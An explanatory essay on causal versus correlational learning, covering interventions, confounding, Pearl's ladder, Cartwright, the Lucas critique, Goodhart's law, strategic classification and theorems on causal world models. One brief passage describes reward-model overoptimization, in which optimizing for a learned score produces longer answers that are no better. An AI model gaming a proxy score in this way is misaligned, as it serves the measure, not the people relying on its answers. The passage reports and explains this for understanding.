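# Causal and Correlational Representation in Machine Learning, and Why Interventions on Correlates Fail

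## How co-occurrence differs from causation

Two events are correlated if learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. One causes the other if changing the first from outside, without directly changing anything else, changes the second. People confuse correlation with causation because they often occur together, but two events can be correlated even when neither influences the other.

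Machine learning programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from hand-written rules, and most of them rely on correlation. Training adjusts a program until it predicts some outcome well from the other data in each recorded case. This works for forecasting, but it can mislead someone who uses the forecast to decide what to change. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) repeats a well-known example in which European regions with more storks have higher birth rates. A model can therefore predict births well across those regions from the number of storks. If someone used the same model to predict the effect of doubling a region's storks, it would wrongly predict a large rise in births.

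Here, a correlate is a variable that carries statistical information about an outcome, whether or not changing the variable changes the outcome. The relationship need not be linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines A and B as independent when P(A | B), the probability of A given B, equals P(A), and as correlated otherwise.

### A barometer and a storm

In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* also uses, low air pressure both makes a barometer's needle fall and brings storms. The needle has no effect on the weather.

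Suppose pressure is low with probability 0.3. The needle falls with probability 0.9 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. Over 1,000 typical days that gives:

| Pressure | Needle | Days | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | 270 | 216 |
| Low | Stays up | 30 | 24 |
| Not low | Falls | 70 | 7 |
| Not low | Stays up | 630 | 63 |

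When an observer sees the barometer needle fall, the probability of a storm that day is about 0.66, since storms occur on 223 of the 340 days when it falls. When the needle stays up, the probability is only 87/660, or about 0.13, so the needle is a good predictor of storms.

If someone pushes the needle down by hand every morning, pressure is still low on 300 of the 1,000 days. Storms occur on 240 of those days and on 70 of the other 700, so the probability of a storm is 310/1,000, or 0.31. It is also 0.31 if someone holds the needle up every morning. Moving the needle does not change the chance of a storm. It also makes the needle useless for predicting storms, because its position no longer depends on the pressure.

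If the experimenter checks the pressure first and sets the barometer needle to match, the needle and the storm stay correlated, and the experiment can't show whether one causes the other. An intervention must therefore meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock. It alone must set the variable's value. It must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable, as a pill does when the act of taking it cheers the patient up. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect the outcome by another route, and the intervention must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. Flipping a coin to decide who gets a drug is the usual way to come close to meeting these conditions.

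### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. The barometer's graph is needle ← pressure → storm. Pressure is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other.

A correlation can be confounded even when the correlate does affect the outcome. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a job-training programme as its running example. Education and motivation make people more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. If the programme also helps people find work, the raw difference in employment between participants and everyone else combines the programme's effect with the effects of education and motivation.

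A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, a gas knob changes the gas level, which changes the flame. If we compare only cases with the same gas level, the knob will appear to have no effect on the flame, because we have held the mediator fixed.

A collider is a common effect of two causes. Looking only at cases that share the effect creates a correlation between causes that had none, whereas holding a confounder fixed removes one. Suppose a child sometimes pushes the needle down, regardless of the weather. The push and the pressure are independent, but they are correlated among days with a fallen needle. On those days, the probability of low pressure is 0.79 if nobody pushed the needle and 0.3, its usual value, if the child did.

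Arrows show what depends on what but not how. A structural causal model (SCM) adds the how, with one equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and a noise term for everything left out. For the barometer, with Z for pressure, X for the needle and Y for the storm:

$$Z = f_Z(\varepsilon_Z),\qquad X = f_X(Z,\varepsilon_X),\qquad Y = f_Y(Z,\varepsilon_Y)$$

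The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. In the model, do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrows into X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill whose knob, gas level and flame are all at 3 (high), so the meat comes out well done. Setting the flame to 1 by some means other than the knob or gas makes the meat rare. The knob and gas level stay at 3, because a change affects only variables further along the arrows.

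The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged is called autonomy, and it can be false. Wang and colleagues point out that a patient who knows about a treatment may behave or report symptoms differently. In that case, the equation for the outcome has changed too.

With independent noise terms, an SCM without loops gives a joint probability that splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

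$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{i} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

An intervention on X removes X's own factor and keeps the rest. This is the truncated factorisation formula:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid do(X=x))=\prod_{i:\,V_i\neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

This formula holds for combinations of values in which X equals x; all others have probability zero. For the barometer, the full product is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z). Dropping P(x | z) and summing over pressure gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the same figure as the day count.

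### Getting the effect without touching anything

Sometimes nobody can intervene, but the confounder is on record. The effect may then still be computable from passive data, by back-door adjustment:

$$P(y \mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y \mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Ordinary conditioning differs from this in a single place:

$$P(y \mid x)=\sum_z P(y \mid x,z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

Conditioning and adjustment average the same storm rates but use different weights. In the table, storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, whether or not the needle falls. Conditioning on a fallen needle gives low pressure a weight of 0.79, because fallen needles mostly come from low-pressure days. Adjustment gives it a weight of 0.3, its share of all days, which makes the probability of a storm 0.31 for both needle positions. The treatment effect, meaning the difference an intervention makes to the outcome, is therefore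 zero, although the conditional probabilities differ by 0.52.

The adjustment set z must block every back-door path from X to Y, meaning every path that starts with an arrow into X, and it must contain nothing that X influences. Conditioning on a confounder blocks the path through it. A collider already blocks its path, and conditioning on it opens that path, so controlling for every available variable can introduce bias.

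The data must also include every value of X for every kind of case. Here the estimate relies heavily on the 30 low-pressure days with a raised needle. The set of recorded confounders must be complete too. Stith and colleagues call this the main drawback of the approach, since in practice no test on the data can rule out an unrecorded confounder.

### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl sorts questions by what it takes to answer them, in an ordering known as the ladder of causation. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, matches its rungs to seeing, doing and imagining. The barometer supplies one question for each:

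| Rung | Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | The needle has fallen. How likely is a storm? | 0.66 |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | Someone pushes the needle down. How likely is a storm? | 0.31 |
| Counterfactual | P(y<sub>x</sub> \| x′, y′) | The needle fell and a storm came. Would it have come had someone held the needle up? | Certainly |

The counterfactual answer is certain because the needle does not appear in the storm's equation, so the same pressure and noise produce the same storm whatever the needle reads.

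Most counterfactuals are harder. If a day of low pressure brought a storm, would the storm have come had the pressure not been low? Suppose a perfect experiment showed that, of 100 comparable days, 80 would have storms if the pressure were forced low and 10 would if it were kept from being low. Those 10 days might all be among the 80, or they might all be among the other 20. The probability that the storm would have come anyway could therefore be anything from 0 to 10/80, or 0.125. No further experiment can narrow this range, because no day can be observed both with and without low pressure. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual quantities in general depend on how a case's possible outcomes are related, which even a randomised trial does not reveal.

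A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, and one that can answer questions about interventions can also answer questions about association. The reverse does not hold without further assumptions, as *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves for almost all structural causal models. The paper places supervised learning, which fits a program to labelled examples, at the level of association, and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results, at the level of intervention.

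### What training to predict puts into a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list, until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate numbers, called activations, form the network's representation of the input. No one assigns them a meaning. Training adjusts the layers to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers, and the representation comes to hold whatever information in the input helps reduce it.

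Suppose a storm forecaster's loss is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a storm, 0 for none). A program that always outputs 0.31 has a loss of 0.214. One that outputs 0.66 or 0.13 depending on the needle has a loss of 0.152, so training will favor using the needle. The needle doesn't affect the weather, but the loss depends only on how closely the forecasts match the recorded storms, and the needle improves that match for a program without a pressure reading. Training favors any correlate that stays reliable throughout the training data for the same reason.

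Training does not always favor correlates over causes. Given an exact pressure reading, the forecaster could reach 0.111, and the needle would then add no useful information. Models learn to use correlates when the cause is missing from the input, noisy, or harder to extract. Raw data such as pixels or text rarely include a separate, clean measurement of the cause.

The disadvantage of relying on the needle appears when conditions change. If someone permanently pins the needle down, the forecaster that reads it outputs 0.66 every day and its loss rises to 0.33, which is worse than the loss of the program that always ignored the needle.

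### Three questions about one model

The claim that a model has "learned causes" can mean that it represents causal relationships in the world, that some feature inside the model causes the model's output, or that acting on its predictions produces the intended result. People often confuse these meanings, but evidence for one may not support another.

Knowledge of the world is causal if it covers interventions as well as observations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states this condition in Pearl's terms, requiring the model to represent P(p | do(X = x)), where p is the feature of the world in question, and not just P(p | X = x). Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, make the same distinction between a probabilistic model, which gives one joint distribution, and a causal model, which also gives the distribution under every intervention.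 In their proofs, an agent counts as having learned a causal model if an outsider could reconstruct that model from the agent's choices as conditions shift. The needle-reading forecaster fails both tests because it represents the conditional probabilities, 0.66 and 0.13, but not the probability under intervention, 0.31.

An internal feature causes a network's output if changing the feature changes the output. In the forecaster, changing the activations that encode "needle down" changes the forecast, so the feature causes the prediction even though the needle does not cause the storm. A network can also hold a concept that its output does not depend on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a simple classifier (a probe) can tell from one layer's activations whether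 the model will refuse, those activations are associated with refusal. But they might not cause it, because some other concept, encoded in earlier layers, might drive both. Testing for causation requires replacing the activations and watching the output, as researchers do when they steer a model. Causation may also be a matter of degree in practice. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that language model features that look important by correlation turn out to be only partly causal.

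Whether acting on a prediction works depends on the action as much as on the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella does not affect the rain, and its benefit if it rains is already known, so the decision requires only a forecast, which can come from a barometer. Some public programmes are close to this case, such as those that work like insurance and reliably help once a misfortune strikes. A forecast is not enough when the action is meant to change the predicted outcome. A job-training office that ranks applicants by their risk of staying unemployed can identify who is likely to struggle, but the people at highest risk may not be the ones whom training helps most. To choose applicants by how much training would help them, the office needs an estimate of the treatment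 effect for each kind of applicant.

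## Why changing a correlate can fail or backfire

Even when X predicts Y, trying to change Y by changing X can fail or backfire in five main ways. In the simplest, X and Y have a common cause, as in the barometer example, and changing X does nothing to Y. The same is true under reverse causation, where Y causes X. For example, a child's fever raises a thermometer's reading, but dipping the thermometer in cold water leaves the child just as ill.

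A correlation can also come from how the data were selected. Suppose half of a firm's 100 applicants have a degree, half program well, and the two are independent. The firm hires the 75 people who have at least one of the two. Of the 50 employees with a degree, 25 program well, but all 25 employees without one do. This correlation appears because the staff records include only people who were hired, and being hired is a collider, a variable affected by both traits. If a manager concluded from the records that degrees make people worse programmers and persuaded future applicants to skip university, this would not change how well they program.

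Sometimes X does increase Y, but also reduces it by a second path. Suppose an hour of overtime adds three units of output this week, but the resulting tiredness reduces output by four units over the next month. Records that match each week's overtime to the same week's output will show the gain but not the larger loss. A drug that improves a risk marker but damages the heart by another route fails in the same way.

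Finally, the relation may hold only until someone acts on it. Exam marks can be a good guide to what pupils know until teachers start drilling pupils on past papers. In this case, a correct causal graph of the old situation is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention, because acting on the relation changes the equations.

### How a helpful drug can look harmful

In the barometer example, acting on the correlate is merely useless. It does harm when X has an effect of its own that runs against the correlation. Let Z be the severity of a patient's illness, X the dose of a drug and Y the patient's symptoms a week later, each measured from its average. Doctors give sicker patients more of the drug, and the drug relieves symptoms:

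$$X = Z + \varepsilon_X,\qquad Y = 2Z - 0.5X + \varepsilon_Y$$

Z and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Intervening to raise the dose by one unit lowers symptoms by 0.5, so the causal effect is −0.5.

A regression of Y on X finds the straight line that best predicts symptoms from dose. Its slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), where the covariance measures how far two variables move together. The dose has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with severity is 1. Its covariance with symptoms is therefore 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the slope is +0.5. Patients on higher doses have worse symptoms. If a hospital cut every dose by one unit for that reason, it would expect symptoms to fall by 0.5, but they would rise by 0.5. A larger sample would not help, because it would only bring the estimated slope closer to +0.5.

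The general case is Y = βX + γZ + noise, where the noise is uncorrelated with X. Taking the covariance of both sides with X and dividing by Var(X) gives:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}}_{\text{slope}} = \underbrace{\beta}_{\text{effect}} + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The last term is the effect of Z on Y times the average difference in Z associated with a one-unit difference in X. Here it is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which turns −0.5 into +0.5. The sign reverses whenever this term has the opposite sign to β and is larger in magnitude. If γ were 1 instead of 2, the two would cancel, and a drug that works would appear to have no effect. Assigning doses at random makes Cov(X, Z) zero, so the slope equals the effect. If severity was recorded, including it in the regression also recovers −0.5.

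A program trained to predict symptoms from dose alone learns a slope of +0.5, even though the true effect is −0.5. Ignoring the dose gives an average squared error of 3.5. Using the learned slope reduces the error to 3.0, while using the true effect raises it to 5.0. The learned slope is still the right one for a nurse who knows only the doses and wants to see the sickest patients first, because the nurse is using the dose to select patients, not changing the dose.

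### Cartwright on effective strategies

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) that this difference between selecting and changing cannot be explained without causal laws. Bertrand Russell had held that science contains only laws of association, which describe how often things occur together, and that causal principles can't be derived from them. Cartwright agreed that causal principles can't be derived from laws of association, but she held that science contains causal laws as well.

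Cartwright's argument starts from a letter in which TIAA, an insurer of college teachers, told her that its policyholders live longer than average, but that it would be untrue to say that buying a policy would make her live longer. Whether a strategy works is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. For example, canal builders found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not. Decision theorists at the time usually counted a strategy S as effective for a goal G if P(G | S) > P(G). By that test, buying the policy is an effective way to live longer.

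Cartwright's main example is smoking in a population where smokers exercise more. To put numbers on it, suppose half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers exercise but only 20% of non-smokers do. The rates of heart disease might be:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 10% | 5% |
| Do not exercise | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 16% | 25% |

Smoking is worse for people who exercise and for people who don't, but smokers as a whole have less heart disease. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Cartwright's remedy is to compare within groups that share all the other causes of the goal. If K<sub>j</sub> stands for each combination of those causes, S is an effective strategy for G when:

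$$\sum_j P(G \mid S,K_j)\,P(K_j) > \sum_j P(G \mid K_j)\,P(K_j)$$

If the "goal" is heart disease, the left side is 25% and the right side is 20.5%, so smoking is an effective way to bring it about. The left side has the same form as back-door adjustment.

The result depends on how the population is grouped, because a third variable with the right correlations can reverse any association. Cartwright's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men overall but at about the same rate in most departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. This counts as a defence against the charge of discrimination because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. If the gap had vanished when applicants were grouped by roller-skating ability, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. The admission figures alone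 don't show why one grouping is relevant and the other isn't. Cartwright concludes that if the effectiveness of strategies is objective, causal laws must be objective too.

One could object that roller skating would not change the true probabilities, and only seems to because the samples are small. Cartwright replies that some of these accidental correlations persist over time and across random samples, so statistical tests cannot eliminate them.

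The argument's practical claim, that choosing what to hold fixed takes causal knowledge, has held up well. Cartwright's formula requires more of this knowledge than back-door adjustment does, because it needs a full list of the goal's causes. In the Berkeley case, if being a woman influences which department a person applies to, department is a mediator. Holding it fixed then tests whether departments treated applicants equally, but leaves out any disadvantage that came through the choice of department.

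### When people respond to the policy

Cartwright's examples involve causal laws that stay the same while someone uses them. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the equations in economic models change when governments use them to set policy. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the equations that economists were using to predict its results.

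Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that output is higher and unemployment lower when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, each supplier sees the price of its own goods but can't immediately tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. Suppliers therefore produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + b\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

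If b = 0.5 and suppliers expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation puts output 1% above trend. As long as expectations stay at 2%, the slope in the records stays at 0.5. But if the government holds inflation at 4% permanently, suppliers come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend. Inflation does raise output in this model, without any confounder, but only when it is higher than suppliers expect.

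The same action can have different effects depending on the rule that governs it. Lucas compared two versions of a tax credit for business investment. In one, firms expect the credit to be permanent once it starts. In the other, it typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, so firms hurry to invest before it ends. By Lucas's rough calculation, switching on the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect of switching on the permanent one.

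Lucas noted that economic models can still forecast accurately for a few quarters, because forecasters constantly re-estimate their equations as behaviour drifts. That accuracy is not evidence that the models can compare policies. Lucas thought economists could still compare fixed rules that the public knows and understands, because people respond to such rules more predictably.

### Goodhart's law

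In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation through the money supply. Each tended to target the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

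Britain had already seen one such breakdown. Hacche's 1974 Bank of England paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, took an equation for the broad money supply that fitted 1963 to 1971 and tested it on the next ten quarters. The equation underpredicted money growth in nine of them, eight times by a statistically significant margin. In 1971 the Bank had freed banks to compete, and they had begun bidding for large deposits, which made holding money more attractive. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation helped explain the growth.

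This supports Lucas's point better than Goodhart's, because the reform changed how banks behaved but didn't make broad money a target. A chosen target might also do worse than the alternatives because of how it was selected. If a central bank picks the measure with the best record, some of that record is probably luck, so the relation will tend to weaken even if nobody acts on it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that relying on a measure can fail. Choosing cases by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors (regressional Goodhart), and pushing a measure to extremes can take it outside the range where its relation to the goal held (extremal Goodhart). Neither of these requires an intervention. In causal Goodhart, the person in charge acts in a way that breaks the relation, while in adversarial Goodhart, other people with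 their own goals break it.

The causal variant can take three forms in a school. A head teacher who alters the recorded grades changes only the measure. Handing out the exam answers interferes one step earlier, between what pupils know and the grades they get. The third form is acting on a common cause. Suppose marks on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. Training everyone in test-taking can raise both marks, but pupils then differ less in that skill, so each mark predicts the other less well.

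The same can happen in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that scores answers may learn to give longer answers higher scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, find more generally that learning from data without accounting for its causal structure can make the measure diverge from the true goal.

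How bad the result is depends on both the causal graph and how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap takes extreme values. When very large gaps are relatively common, the highest scores can come mostly from the gap, and optimizing for them can damage the goal.

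### Gaming and improvement

Many predictive systems score people who know, or can guess, how the scoring works. Strategic classification is the study of how these people change their data to get a better score. Early work treated every such change as cheating. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, used causal graphs to distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true label.

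Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers. If skill leads people to contribute and not the other way round, they score better without becoming more skilled. Past data could show the same correlation in both cases.

Formally, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the new score minus the cost of the change. The improvement that a scoring rule f brings about is the average true label after people respond, minus the average before:

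$$I(f) = E[Y_{\text{after response}}] - E[Y]$$

A rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. Miller and colleagues show that checking whether a rule uses only causes of the label isn't enough to tell which it encourages. In their counterexample, X causes the label Y, and Y causes Z. These could stand for study, knowledge and an exam mark. The rule rewards only the mark. The cost of raising X and Z includes a term k × (change in X) × (change in Z), and with costs scaled as in the paper, knowledge changes by −k. If studying makes it easier to raise the mark, k is negative and people learn more. If studying and exam tricks compete for the same time, k is positive and the reward for marks reduces knowledge.

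Their main theorem shows that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out the direction of causation. A procedure for designing such incentives would take past data and a description of how hard each variable is to change, then either return a scoring rule that improves the label or report that none exists. This procedure could also find the direction of a direct link between two variables, A and B, if B were treated as the label and people could change only A. If A causes B, a suitable rule exists and the procedure returns it. If B causes A, changing A can't improve B, so the procedure reports that no rule exists. Running it once for each link would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, which generally can't be determined from passive data.

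The proof assumes that some change to a cause always improves the average of its effect. That is true in a broad class of models, but not if, for example, X only makes Y more variable. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any label and any costs, so a single employer might still hit on a good incentive by luck. Miller and colleagues don't think the result makes the task hopeless, since experiments and background knowledge can supply the missing causal information.

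Gaming matters even to a company that cares only about accurate predictions. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) compares classifiers that use only causes of the label with classifiers that use only correlates. If contributions build skill, an applicant who goes from 10 contributions to 20 gains the skill that goes with 20, and the old relation still holds, provided the label's unrecorded causes are independent of the recorded ones. If contributions merely reflect skill, people with 20 contributions now include both those who always had 20 and those who padded their record. P(y | x) has changed, and the company can't tell the two groups apart by collecting more data from the new population.

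The change in the correlation can also be useful for correcting a model. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university where high-school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success, but only grades affect it. If the university rewards grades, applicants study harder and then do better, so the correlation holds. If it rewards cars, applicants rent expensive ones for the visit day, the correlation weakens, and the next update to the admissions formula gives cars less weight.

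In their mathematical version, the learner publishes a weight for each feature, and each person spends a limited budget on the one feature that raises the score most for its cost. The learner periodically refits the weights to all the data so far. With enough people, and a suitable rule for choosing between equally good fits, the weights approach the true effects. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because people's responses supply the interventions that passive data lack. The university is running an unplanned experiment, and while it learns the true effects, it admits some students because of their rented cars.

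The result depends on the strong assumptions that the true relation is linear, that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged, and that the changes are real. If applicants forge their grades instead of studying, their knowledge stays the same, and grades will look useless even though earning better ones would have helped.

### When a correlate is enough

The barometer figures show how useful a correlate can be for a decision that needs only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of inconvenience and being caught in a storm without one causes 3, so carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of a storm is above a third. Over 1,000 days, never carrying one causes 930 units and always carrying one causes 1,000. Carrying one only when the needle falls causes 601 units, 340 from carrying the umbrella and 261 from the 87 storms that come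 when the needle is up. This is about a third less than never carrying one.

This works as long as the decision doesn't change the outcome being forecast, the decision's benefit under each outcome is known, and the correlation continues to hold. A decision made at a large enough scale can change the outcome. A company building one windmill can rely on past wind speeds, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that many windmills in one area slow the wind. The correlation can also stop holding once people know it is being used. An employer can pick good engineers by their open-source record, even if contributing teaches them nothing, until applicants learn that the employer looks at it.

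## Theorems on what observation reveals and what adaptable agents must know

The proof by Miller and colleagues relied on the fact that passive data generally can't show which of two linked variables causes the other. The barometer illustrates this. Its records fit a model in which pressure moves the needle, but they fit a model in which the needle moves the pressure equally well:

| | Pressure moves needle | Needle moves pressure |
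|---|---|---|
| Starting variable | Pressure is low with probability 0.3 | Needle falls with probability 0.34 |
| Variable that responds | Needle falls with probability 0.9 if pressure is low, 0.1 if not | Pressure is low with probability 0.794 if the needle falls, 0.045 if not |
| Days per 1,000 with low pressure and a fallen needle | 270 | 270 |
| Chance of low pressure if someone pushes the needle down | 0.3 | 0.794 |
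| Chance of a fallen needle if someone lowers the pressure | 0.9 | 0.34 |

The models also agree on the other three combinations of pressure and needle. They are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same probability to everything an observer could record. More days of records would make the estimates of those probabilities more precise without favouring either model. People know which model is right because they know how barometers work or have pushed a needle and seen no change in the weather.

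Recording a third variable can rule out some causal graphs. Suppose X and Y are correlated, but become independent once we know Z. This rules out a graph in which X and Y both cause Z, unless two influences happen to cancel exactly. It doesn't distinguish the chain X → Z → Y from the chain Y → Z → X. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the variable at the start of the chain is a fair coin flip and each later variable copies the one before it, with occasional errors. If 10% of copies are wrong in both chains, they produce identical records. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the chain that starts at X, while the probability stays at 0.5 in the chain that starts at Y.

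An action can affect an outcome even when the two are completely uncorrelated. In another of their examples, worked out here for 400 patients, 200 recover whether or not they are treated, 100 never recover, and 100 recover only with treatment. Doctors happen to treat half of the first group, all of the second and none of the third. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so treatment looks useless. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

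### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem, the result by Bareinboim and colleagues that the facts on one of Pearl's rungs almost never determine all the facts on the rung above. Here "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because every causal model has a rival that produces the same passive data but predicts a different result for some intervention. If some of the variables are correlated, the proof builds a rival in which one hidden variable sets all of them at once. In the rival to the barometer model, each day's pressure, needle position and weather effectively come from a list written in advance, so forcing one of them never changes the others. If the variables are all independent,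 the proof adds a hidden effect like the one in the treatment example. Exceptions do occur between intervention and counterfactuals, where a deterministic relationship, for example, can let experiments answer every counterfactual question.

The theorem does not rule out methods such as back-door adjustment, because they use a causal graph as well as data. Cartwright used the phrase "no causes in, no causes out" to describe the need for such causal assumptions.

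A neural network with enough capacity can approximate any function, but that doesn't guarantee it will learn the right causal model, even from a large amount of data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why. It defines a neural causal model as an SCM with a neural network in place of each equation. Two networks that share a noise term can represent a hidden confounder.

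Xia and colleagues prove that, for any loop-free causal model whose variables have finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it on all three rungs. They also prove that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so fitting passive data makes the networks match the first rung but almost never guarantees a match on the others. For the barometer, a network that computes the needle from the pressure can fit the records perfectly, and so can one that computes the pressure from the needle. A larger network can represent both models, but the records still don't determine which one is right.

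They solve this by supplying the causal graph and considering only neural models that respect it. Their algorithm then checks whether the data and the graph together determine the effect in question, and estimates the effect if they do. The networks estimate the effect, but the causal assumptions come from whoever drew the graph. These results apply to data from a system that nobody has intervened on, so they don't settle what a language model can learn from text that describes experiments.

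### What an agent needs to adapt

Richens and Everitt studied the converse problem. They proved that if an agent makes good decisions after a wide range of interventions, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of its environment.

In this setting, the environment is a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The graph includes every common cause, even those the agent cannot observe. The agent makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. The agent's regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy.

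The environment then changes through local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping "yes" and "no". A mixture of interventions is a random choice among several, with stated probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force, but can't retrain. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor has to make good decisions without first trying things at random.

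Their first theorem covers agents that choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all decision tasks, these choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables that affect the utility only because the agent consults them. For example, if an agent uses the barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella, its choices also reveal how pressure moves the needle.

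The second theorem covers agents that make mistakes. If an agent's regret never exceeds δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to δ. Some weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. Conversely, the third theorem shows that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions for any utility function over the same variables, and the regret grows in proportion to the model's error. An approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for adapting to all these changes.

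### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y. Let X be low pressure, Y a storm, and the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 1, as before, and being caught in a storm without it lowers utility by 3. The agent can't see the weather but knows which interventions are in force.

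Suppose an outsider knows these costs and wants to find the probability of a storm when someone forces the pressure low, which is 0.8. With the pressure forced low, the agent carries the umbrella, because leaving it at home would cost 2.4 on average. If someone prevents storms altogether, the agent leaves the umbrella at home. The outsider now offers mixtures, with the pressure forced low with probability q and storms prevented otherwise. The expected cost of each decision changes in a straight line as q rises, so the best decision switches exactly once, at:

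$$q_{\text{crit}}=\left(1-\frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_2}\right)^{-1}$$

Here Δ₁ is the advantage of carrying the umbrella when the pressure is forced low, which is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Δ₂ is its advantage when there are no storms, which is −1. The agent therefore switches at q = 1/2.4, or about 0.417. The outsider can find this point by trying many random values of q and recording how often the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

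The outsider also knows from the costs that carrying an umbrella becomes worthwhile when the chance of a storm passes one third. If the chance reaches one third at q = 0.417, the chance of a storm under forced low pressure must be 0.333/0.417, or 0.8. The same method gives 0.1 when someone keeps the pressure from being low. Since these chances differ, pressure must affect storms. In Richens and Everitt's version, the utility depends directly on both X and Y, so the method also tests whether Y affects X.

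For larger graphs, the outsider fixes every variable but one and checks which of the fixed variables affect it. The proof starts with the direct causes of the utility, then moves to their causes, and so on back through the graph.

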